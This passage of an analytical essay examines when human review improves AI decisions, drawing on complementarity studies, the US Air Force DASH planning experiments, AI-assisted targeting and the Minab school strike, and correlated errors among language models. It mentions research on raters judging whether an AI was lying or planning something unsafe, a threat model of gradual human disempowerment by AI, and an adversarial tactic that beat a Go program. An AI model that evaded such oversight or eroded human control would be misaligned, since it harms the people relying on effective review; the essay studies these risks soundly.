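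The public may also want a person to answer for a decision, and may accept some loss of accuracy in return. By the formula, the reviewer in the table adds 335 wrong decisions in every 10,000 with the 97 per cent system. That might be acceptable for parole hearings, where a prisoner can reasonably want a person to hear him out, but it is harder to defend for cancer scans. A hospital might get accountability with fewer wrong decisions by making a named doctor answer for the choice of system and its record instead of for every scan.

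*d* and *f* are also likely to change as the AI improves. If mistakes became so rare that the reviewer got out of practice and her *d* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, she would improve on the 97 per cent system only if her *f* were below about 0.006. But *f* may fall too, because people reject less advice from a system they trust. Loconte and colleagues' participants departed less from the accurate detector than from the poor one. If both *d* and *f* fall to zero, the reviewer approves everything and has no effect on accuracy. The formula also ignores the time review takes, which matters in an emergency.

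### How real reviewers do

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating *d* and *f* for real people. It combines ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it was right and people had initially disagreed, they switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of cases. When it was wrong and they had initially been right, they kept their own answer in 80 per cent of cases.

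These averages imply a *d* of about 0.45 and an *f* of about 0.18, at which review would lower accuracy from 77 to about 73.5 per cent. In some of the datasets, though, people with advice were more accurate than the AI. The people in these datasets stuck to their own first answers, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed the chatbot even when it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in between 22 and 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. By the same rough arithmetic, this only raises accuracy to about 77 per cent, the same as the AI alone. An institution that insists on human approval might still prefer this method,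 because it would lose little accuracy and its staff would keep practising on real cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of experiments. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine tests of accuracy, speed and quality, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

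The loss came from tasks in which people chose among set options, which averaged −0.27. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, averaged a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job and then the person picked an answer.

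Whether people or the AI were better on their own mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team ran the same experiment with different materials and got both outcomes. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73, but together they managed only 69. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73, and together they reached 90, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every hundred photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results differ because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer.

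"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a hospital may not know in advance which is better. Once it knows, it has little reason to settle for less, at least on accuracy.

### Stronger AI has not solved the problem

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, and all of them are now old. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

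That looks like a bigger loss than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Human-AI combinations did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the 2024 explanation for creative work, although these studies may have differed in other ways.

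In recent medical trials, doctors did much better with AI advice, but there was little sign that they improved on the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, while those using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead could be due to chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies published by mid-2025. In those that tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it didn't consistently beat it.

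AI advice can make doctors much more accurate. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 15 senior doctors raised their accuracy from 59 to 83 per cent after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 27 less senior doctors went from 42 to 69 per cent. This is a strong argument for giving doctors the AI, but deciding whether they should be able to overrule it also requires comparing their accuracy with that of the AI alone.

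### What it takes to beat both

Complementarity requires the person to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong. Even a perfect judge choosing between their answers could do no better than *a*, the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which only the person is right.

Sometimes a human reviewer is right because she has different information, like the engineer standing on the dyke. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a small study of 62 judges, a minority of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The review suggests that these judges may have been better at picking out what mattered from the additional information they had.

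A person and an AI can also make different errors with the same information. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI was lying or planning something unsafe. Groups of three online raters were right on 62.5 per cent and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent. Only the raters were right on 12.7 per cent and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0 per cent. The raters were also a better second opinion for Sonnet than Google's Gemini was, because Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's.

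But Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that were difficult for AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that, on other tasks, the human raters were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions. That figure excludes one set of factual questions, which the study left out because the AI got 98.3 per cent of them right. For review to improve accuracy on those questions, a reviewer would have to be about 58 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

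Somebody also has to know when to defer, and most attempts fail at this. Xu and colleagues used confidence ratings to choose between the human and AI answers, which raised accuracy only from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to 69.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources.

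Showing people the AI's suggestions can also make their review less useful, by making their judgments more like the AI's. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, they got 20.6 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong right, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. In the formula, both *d* and *f* fell.

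### A case where it worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans and AI together checked facts more accurately than either did alone. Human raters and an AI checker judged whether 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users were accurate. The AI, which had a search engine, was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and the majority view of the human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. If humans had made the final decision on every sentence, accuracy would have been about seven percentage points lower than with the AI alone.

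Instead, the researchers ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. They kept its verdict where confidence was above 62 per cent and used the human verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the humans 71.3 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

The formula explains why this worked. To improve on the AI's verdicts for the 280 doubtful sentences, a reviewer has to be only about one and a half times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. For the rest, where the AI was right about 92 per cent of the time, she would have to be about 12 times as likely. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

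They then tested different kinds of help for the raters. Showing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations from the sources helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With that help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. But the benefit didn't last, and Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". After the raters had more practice, their own accuracy improved, the quotations stopped helping, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

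Teams of people and AI systems sometimes outperform either working alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7 per cent of quiz questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on the team and just over a third for the humans alone. Weak reviewers therefore don't always make a strong system less accurate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models diagnosed over 2,100 written cases more accurately than groups of only professionals or only models, especially when the questions were open-ended.

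Under Jain and colleagues' method, a flood minister would review only the forecasts the system was unsure about. She would have more time for each, and her judgement would be more likely to improve the result. But the system's confidence would determine which forecasts she saw. In the fact-checking study, slightly more than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, which no human would check under this method. Sending all the confident sentences to the raters would have made the results worse, so the minister can't solve the problem by reading every forecast. She needs some other way to learn that a confident forecast is wrong, such as a phone call from an engineer on the dyke.

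## What happens to human judgement when rivals act at machine speed?

A minister who waits for an engineer's phone call loses time, but the river isn't trying to take advantage of the delay. Armies and firms have rivals who might. This is the basis of a competitive argument that people will give up their own judgement even if they would all prefer to keep it:

1. In a contest, the side that decides faster gains an advantage.
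2. Deliberation takes time, so a side whose people think about an AI's recommendations decides more slowly than one whose people just accept them.
3. Neither side can be sure that the other will go on deliberating.
4. Each side therefore gives up deliberation, either to get ahead or to avoid falling behind. Both are then equally fast, so neither has an advantage, and both make worse decisions than before.

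A simple game shows when this reasoning works. Suppose the faster side gains *s* points and the slower side loses *s* points, while a side that skips deliberation loses *e* points because its decisions are worse. If *s* is 3 and *e* is 1, the scores are as follows, with A's score first.

| | B deliberates | B skips deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberates | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A skips deliberation | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

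Whatever B does, A scores higher by skipping deliberation, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and get −1 each, when they could both have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it arises whenever *e* is positive but smaller than *s*. If *e* is larger than *s*, each side does better by deliberating, even against a rival that doesn't.

Sometimes *e* may be negative. The reviewer in the earlier example made a 97 per cent accurate system worse, so an army that removed her would gain both speed and accuracy. Anyone who wanted to keep her would have to count the loss of effective control as a harm in itself. But commanders may underestimate *e*, because civilians suffer much of the harm from a mistaken strike.

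### From armies to firms and governments

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to the whole of society. A firm whose managers insist on making decisions themselves may lose customers to one that lets AI make them faster and more cheaply. The firm's owners might dislike handing over the decisions, but they would do it to avoid bankruptcy.

Governments face similar pressure from other governments, and AI may also give them less reason to care about their own citizens. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they depended on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing and fighting, a government could ignore its citizens with less risk. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less power to make a government respect the result.

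Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could reinforce one another, because rich firms can influence politics and culture, which in turn shape the rules for firms. People could permanently lose influence over both the economy and the state, even if no AI tried to seize power and nobody chose that result.

This argument requires only that AI be cheaper or better than people, not faster, so it could apply even where there is plenty of time to think. It also concerns more than leaders' judgement, because a president could keep full effective control of her decisions and still stop needing the public. Much depends on whether political institutions can survive once the state no longer relies on people's work. Governments court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. But these governments still need other people to work, and in some oil-rich states, where the government can live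 off exports, citizens have very little say.

Competition between firms is easier to restrain than competition between states, because a government can slow all the firms down at once. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. Traders don't fall behind, because their rivals have to pause too. States have no government above them, so they would need a treaty and a way to check that the others were complying.

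### Where speed decides the outcome

Speed matters most when the situation will change before a person can respond. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and would probably lose the ship if they paused to discuss it. Trading firms' computers compete for price differences that last less than a thousandth of a second. In these cases *s* is very large, and the competitive argument is right that people can't approve each action.

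Many of the gravest decisions don't have to be made at machine speed. Governments usually have days or months to decide whether to start a war or accept a peace offer. A country that starts a war also chooses the date, so it can check its first targets beforehand, especially fixed ones such as buildings. Other cases fall in between. If a mobile missile launcher may drive away in 20 minutes, its enemy has time for a two-minute check but not an hour's discussion. American policy on autonomous weapons allows for these differences by requiring human judgement that varies with the system and the mission, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

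Deciding faster also gains little if something else delays the action. If a bomber needs two hours to reach its target, planners who save 15 minutes with AI could spend that time checking the plan, and keep checking it while the aircraft is in the air.

Governments can also sometimes reduce the advantage of acting quickly. A country whose missiles all sit in known silos might have to launch them within minutes of a warning or risk losing them. If it also has submarines that would survive an attack, its leader can wait to find out whether the warning is real. The submarines are expensive, but they give the leader time to think when a mistake would do the most harm.

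### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to see how much AI could speed up planning. Software teams built tools that wrote courses of action, while military staff worked on the same kind of problem by traditional methods. After the first experiment, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

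In DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of their plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the general who described the results expected later versions to make fewer mistakes, but he said a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

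Those checks use up much of the time saved. An officer who needs two minutes per plan will take 20 minutes to check all ten, which is longer than the staff took to write three. If he checks only three, he finishes in just over six minutes. Writing three plans by hand and giving them the same checks would take 22 minutes. With checking included, AI therefore makes the process about three and a half times as fast, which is still a large improvement but far less than 400 times.

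The US Air Force held its DASH-3 experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, with seven software teams and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute. With the best tool, 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

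The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 per cent appears to cover all the human plans. Henley gives no average for the machines and doesn't say how many plans anyone produced. Picking the best of several results makes a group look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, there would be a 74 per cent chance that at least one tool scored 95 per cent or more by luck. A fair comparison would set the average machine against the average human team, or the best machine against the best team.

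Luck may not be the main reason this tool did so well, though. Its developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The score therefore reflects their preparation as well as the tool's ability. In a real war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever the information changed.

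The Air Force also deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how experts perform on familiar work. The conditions were still fair, because wars also give tired people unfamiliar problems, and a tool that remembers the whole briefing would be very useful then.

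The Air Force, which hoped to develop tools like these, scored the plans itself. Neither account says whether the scorers knew which plans came from machines. Organisers also simulated weather only roughly, announcing effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the experiment may not have tested for the kind of sensor error found in DASH-2. None of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. AI has improved a lot since September 2025, so the average tool might well beat experienced planners in a new test.

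Even then, a high score for viability wouldn't show that the commander was in charge. A workable plan can still risk something the commander would have refused to risk, or leave out an option he would have preferred. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that the AI gave the team "a solid starting point to build from". To have effective control, she would need enough time to change that starting point and enough knowledge to notice when it was wrong.

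### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The officer said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

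Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into Maven, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) described Claude's part more narrowly, reporting that it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and didn't directly create targets. Anthropic and the Pentagon were also in dispute over the military's use of the model.

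On that first day, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. In March a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible, The New York Times reported. American forces had been attacking a naval base next door that had once included the school building.

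The mistake began with an outdated record from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets. The record labelled the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used it to create the coordinates. But a fence put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated the building from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field, new public entrances and walls painted blue and pink.

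The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, using a tool that was not connected to the official target database. There may also have been later warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says CNN's sources reported that the Pentagon's targeting software contained repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

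Reports differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into AI models and other software, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and a common human error was more likely. In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

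Both accounts could be true. People failed to update the record, and Maven may then have passed their mistake on to people who trusted it. No official finding has settled the matter. Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

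AI's role in the strike is therefore unknown. The most detailed reporting suggests that Maven recommended the site, but nobody has shown that officers would have caught the mistake without it. Targeting errors also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because of outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had checked.

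David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision about Minab. If he is right, we mainly learn who had formal authority. Even if everyone who approved the strike wanted to spare schools, their decision didn't reflect that aim, because the record they relied on listed the school as a naval facility. The flood minister had the same problem when her summary left out the uninsured farmhouses. In Minab the fault was in a database, and software that turns a database into a list of targets within minutes leaves people less time to find such faults.

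None of this excuses the people involved. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military has a duty to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### What the witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission listed five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch but nobody from the Pentagon. Their testimony is informed opinion about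 a general danger, so it doesn't establish what happened in Minab.

Officers may be as prone to automation bias as the puzzle solvers and doctors in the earlier experiments, who had more time and less at stake. According to Just Security, officers may also be unable to tell how an AI system reached a recommendation or when the system has become unreliable. Congress still lacked basic facts in November, when *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

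### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations an hour and one officer has to approve them. She has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do six an hour, and the other 94 pile up. Checking them all would take 1,000 minutes of work every hour, so it would need 17 reviewers working without breaks.

| Length of each check | Checks per reviewer per hour | Reviewers needed for 100 an hour |
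|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 100 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 17 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 100 |

In 36 seconds, an officer can confirm that the database lists a building as a naval facility, as it did for the school in Minab. She would need more time to open a recent satellite image and notice the sports field. In the earlier formula, her *d*, the share of the system's mistakes that she corrects, would be close to zero for mistakes already in the database.

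The cost of hiring 17 people to keep up with one machine looks modest next to the cost of a war, although no army wants to hire them and the table may therefore seem to support the competitive argument. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven reportedly suggested on the first day would have taken 21 people one eight-hour shift, and spending an hour on each would have taken 125 people. According to The New York Times, two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands. Those analysts have other work, but the United States chose when to start the war and could have done these checks beforehand.

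The military had been cutting the staff who might have done this work. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. If each check takes ten minutes, ten people can do 480 in an eight-hour shift, while one person can do 48. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked the cuts to its finding that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school site.

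### Limits set before the fighting starts

People can keep some control at machine speed by making the important choices in advance. Automated air defences, for example, can already shoot down a missile without human approval, but only within narrow limits that people have set. The flood minister's April instruction about river forecasts was a similar arrangement. An officer who sets such limits has effective control if the system would have behaved differently had she set different limits.

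This works well when people can foresee the situation and the machine can recognise it. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the one in Minab, because the database didn't list the building as a school. Minimum standards for evidence would have been more useful. The military was relying on seven-year-old images, according to The Decoder, so a rule requiring an image from the past month would have delayed the strike until someone obtained one.

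A bill introduced in the House in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Whether that would help depends on the source. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record wasn't produced by AI, but it was wrong, and an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that the two agreed.

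### Slowing down only the gravest choices

Another approach is to reserve slow checks for the decisions that need them most. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose compulsory human checkpoints once a conflict escalates past defined thresholds. People would examine high-risk decisions more closely, while machines would have more freedom, with safeguards, where time is short. They recommend this model to the military but report no tests of it.

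The idea is attractive because two reviewers could check the gravest cases properly and still spend longer on each of the others than one reviewer who treated them all alike. If five of the 100 recommendations each hour are especially grave, spending ten minutes on each would take 50 of the two reviewers' combined 120 minutes. That would leave 70 minutes for the other 95, or about 44 seconds each, compared with 36 seconds each for one reviewer who divided the hour equally.

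But somebody has to pick out the five. If software sorts the targets by their database entries, a school listed as a naval facility will probably end up among the other 95. It would be safer to sort by signs of doubt as well, such as old images, nearby houses or conflicting sources. Annett and Giordano's two rules, to involve people more when the risk is high and less when time is short, conflict when a decision is both grave and urgent. A president warned of a nuclear attack, for example, has the strongest reason to think carefully but perhaps only minutes to do it.

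### Oversight as an advantage

Summers (2026) accepts in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight while using AI to find targets at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign it rather than abandon it, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human. He sees good oversight as a source of strategic advantage.

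Summers's reason is that a strike can be legal and accurate and still be a mistake. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could strike a target lawfully, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. An attack might anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, divide an alliance, or turn local people against the soldiers who rely on them for information. No fixed rule covers such cases, so they are hard to delegate to a system that ranks targets. Summers also argues that NATO's strength has depended partly on other countries' belief that law and democratic scrutiny limit its use of force.

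In terms of the game, Summers thinks that commanders underestimate *e*. If he is right about a particular kind of strike, a country should deliberate about it even without a treaty or any sign that its enemy will do the same. That answers the competitive argument wherever a quick mistake does more harm than a short delay, which probably includes most attacks on fixed buildings. It doesn't help the crew of the ship, because a good reputation won't protect them from a missile that has already been fired. A government that doesn't care what allies or civilians think of it will have a smaller *e*, so it may still find it worthwhile to skip deliberation.

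Summers also wants the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight. This may be the best way to deal with the limited time for review, because software can check 100 targets an hour without 17 extra people. The Decoder mentions comparing every target with a public service such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

The military has moved in this direction since Minab. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official databases by itself. If CNN's sources are right, the earlier software already prompted users to recheck old intelligence, so the new warnings will help only if a strike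 can't go ahead until somebody has dealt with them.

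## Should a leader act on a strategy that no one can explain?

An officer who sees a warning that a target may be a school knows what evidence would settle the question, such as a recent photograph. It is harder to decide whether to follow a plan that looks like a mistake to the whole staff but comes from an AI system that has often been right. Hill, who holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that commanders will increasingly face this choice.

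Hill and Blair expect the best AI systems to find strategies that people would miss, because these systems can search far more possibilities and learn by playing against themselves, without human habits. The more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to see at once why it is good. Asking the system to explain may not help, since it could produce a plausible story that has little to do with the computation behind its recommendation. Hill and Blair compare this to a parent who says that Santa Claus brought the presents under the tree. The commander then has to either follow a plan she doesn't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts his own AI system.

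An AI system's explanation probably isn't a reliable account of how it reached its recommendation, but a reason can be good even if it played no part in the computation. If the system recommends crossing at the ford because the bridge won't carry tanks, an engineer can inspect the bridge. The difficulty arises when the reasons people can check aren't enough to justify the plan, and the only other reason to follow it is that the machine recommended it.

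Hill and Blair also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations while they questioned the system's logic, which slowed their decisions. Hill and Blair treat the delay as a problem, but it might be worthwhile if a hasty move could start a war.

### Vicksburg and Move 37

Their main historical example is the campaign against the Confederate city of Vicksburg in 1863. The Union general Ulysses S. Grant planned to march deep into enemy territory without a protected supply line. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan was reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

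Sherman understood the plan, though, and objected because he didn't think it would work. Grant recalls in his memoirs telling him that going back to Memphis to start again would look like another defeat and discourage the North. Sherman could weigh that reason, and he knew that Grant shared his aims. So the example supports trusting a colleague one disagrees with, which is easier than trusting a plan that nobody can explain.

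It is also an example that ended well. In 1944 the Japanese general Mutaguchi Renya overrode his staff's warnings about supplies and invaded India with about three weeks' food. The attack failed, and tens of thousands of his soldiers died, many of hunger and disease. Any judgment about whether officers should go along with plans that seem reckless has to take into account failures like Mutaguchi's as well as successes like Grant's.

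A better example comes from 2016, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be very strong, and AlphaGo won. Two games later, AlphaGo misjudged the position after a surprising move by Lee, made several strange moves that really were bad, and lost. A spectator couldn't have identified the brilliant moves by their strangeness alone.

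Go is also much easier for a machine than war is. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself and see who won each. Hill and Blair mention AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see everything their opponent is doing. StarCraft is closer to war in that respect, but it still has fixed rules and a clear winner. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under orderly institutional conditions that may not exist in war.

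Some military problems are fairly similar to games. If a ship has 20 interceptors and 30 missiles are approaching, the physics is well known and success is easy to count, so a machine's unexplained choice of targets could deserve a lot of trust. Deciding whether to invade a country is different, because people disagree about what would count as winning, and an army can win every battle without achieving what the government wanted.

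An enemy will also look for weaknesses that ordinary play doesn't reveal. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, using a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to defeat it.

A commander who can't see why a plan should work may still see what losses it would involve, such as the towns her troops would abandon. If she would reject the plan over those losses, she keeps some effective control, but not over losses that are missing from the plan, like the uninsured farmhouses left out of the flood minister's summary.

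### Asking three machines

Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems, so that commanders don't have to trust a single machine. If the systems agree, the commander gets the plan and has reason to trust it, and if they disagree, people investigate. They take the idea from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if separately calculated firing solutions match.

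How well this works depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. But if a shared flaw misleads all three in 5 per cent of cases, they are all wrong at least that often, even if their remaining mistakes are independent.

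| | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| They disagree, so people investigate | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | about 1 in 730 | about 1 in 17 |

The shared flaw makes unanimous answers about 43 times as likely to be wrong. It also makes the systems agree more often, in 86 per cent of cases instead of 73, so a commander who judged them by how often they agreed would wrongly trust them more.

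In the second column, agreement still cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to about 6. If the commander's staff are wrong more often than that, she would do better to follow the machines.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

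Hill and Blair's proposal depends on how often models are wrong together, which that 60 per cent doesn't measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on roughly 30 per cent of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were wrong together on 51. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong roughly one time in 11.

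Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. But the correct answers in this test were the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the models' shared "mistakes" may have been defensible.

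Models also fail together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong. That is 5.2 per cent, close to the shared flaw in the table, although the plausible range is 3 to 8 per cent and a few of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys.

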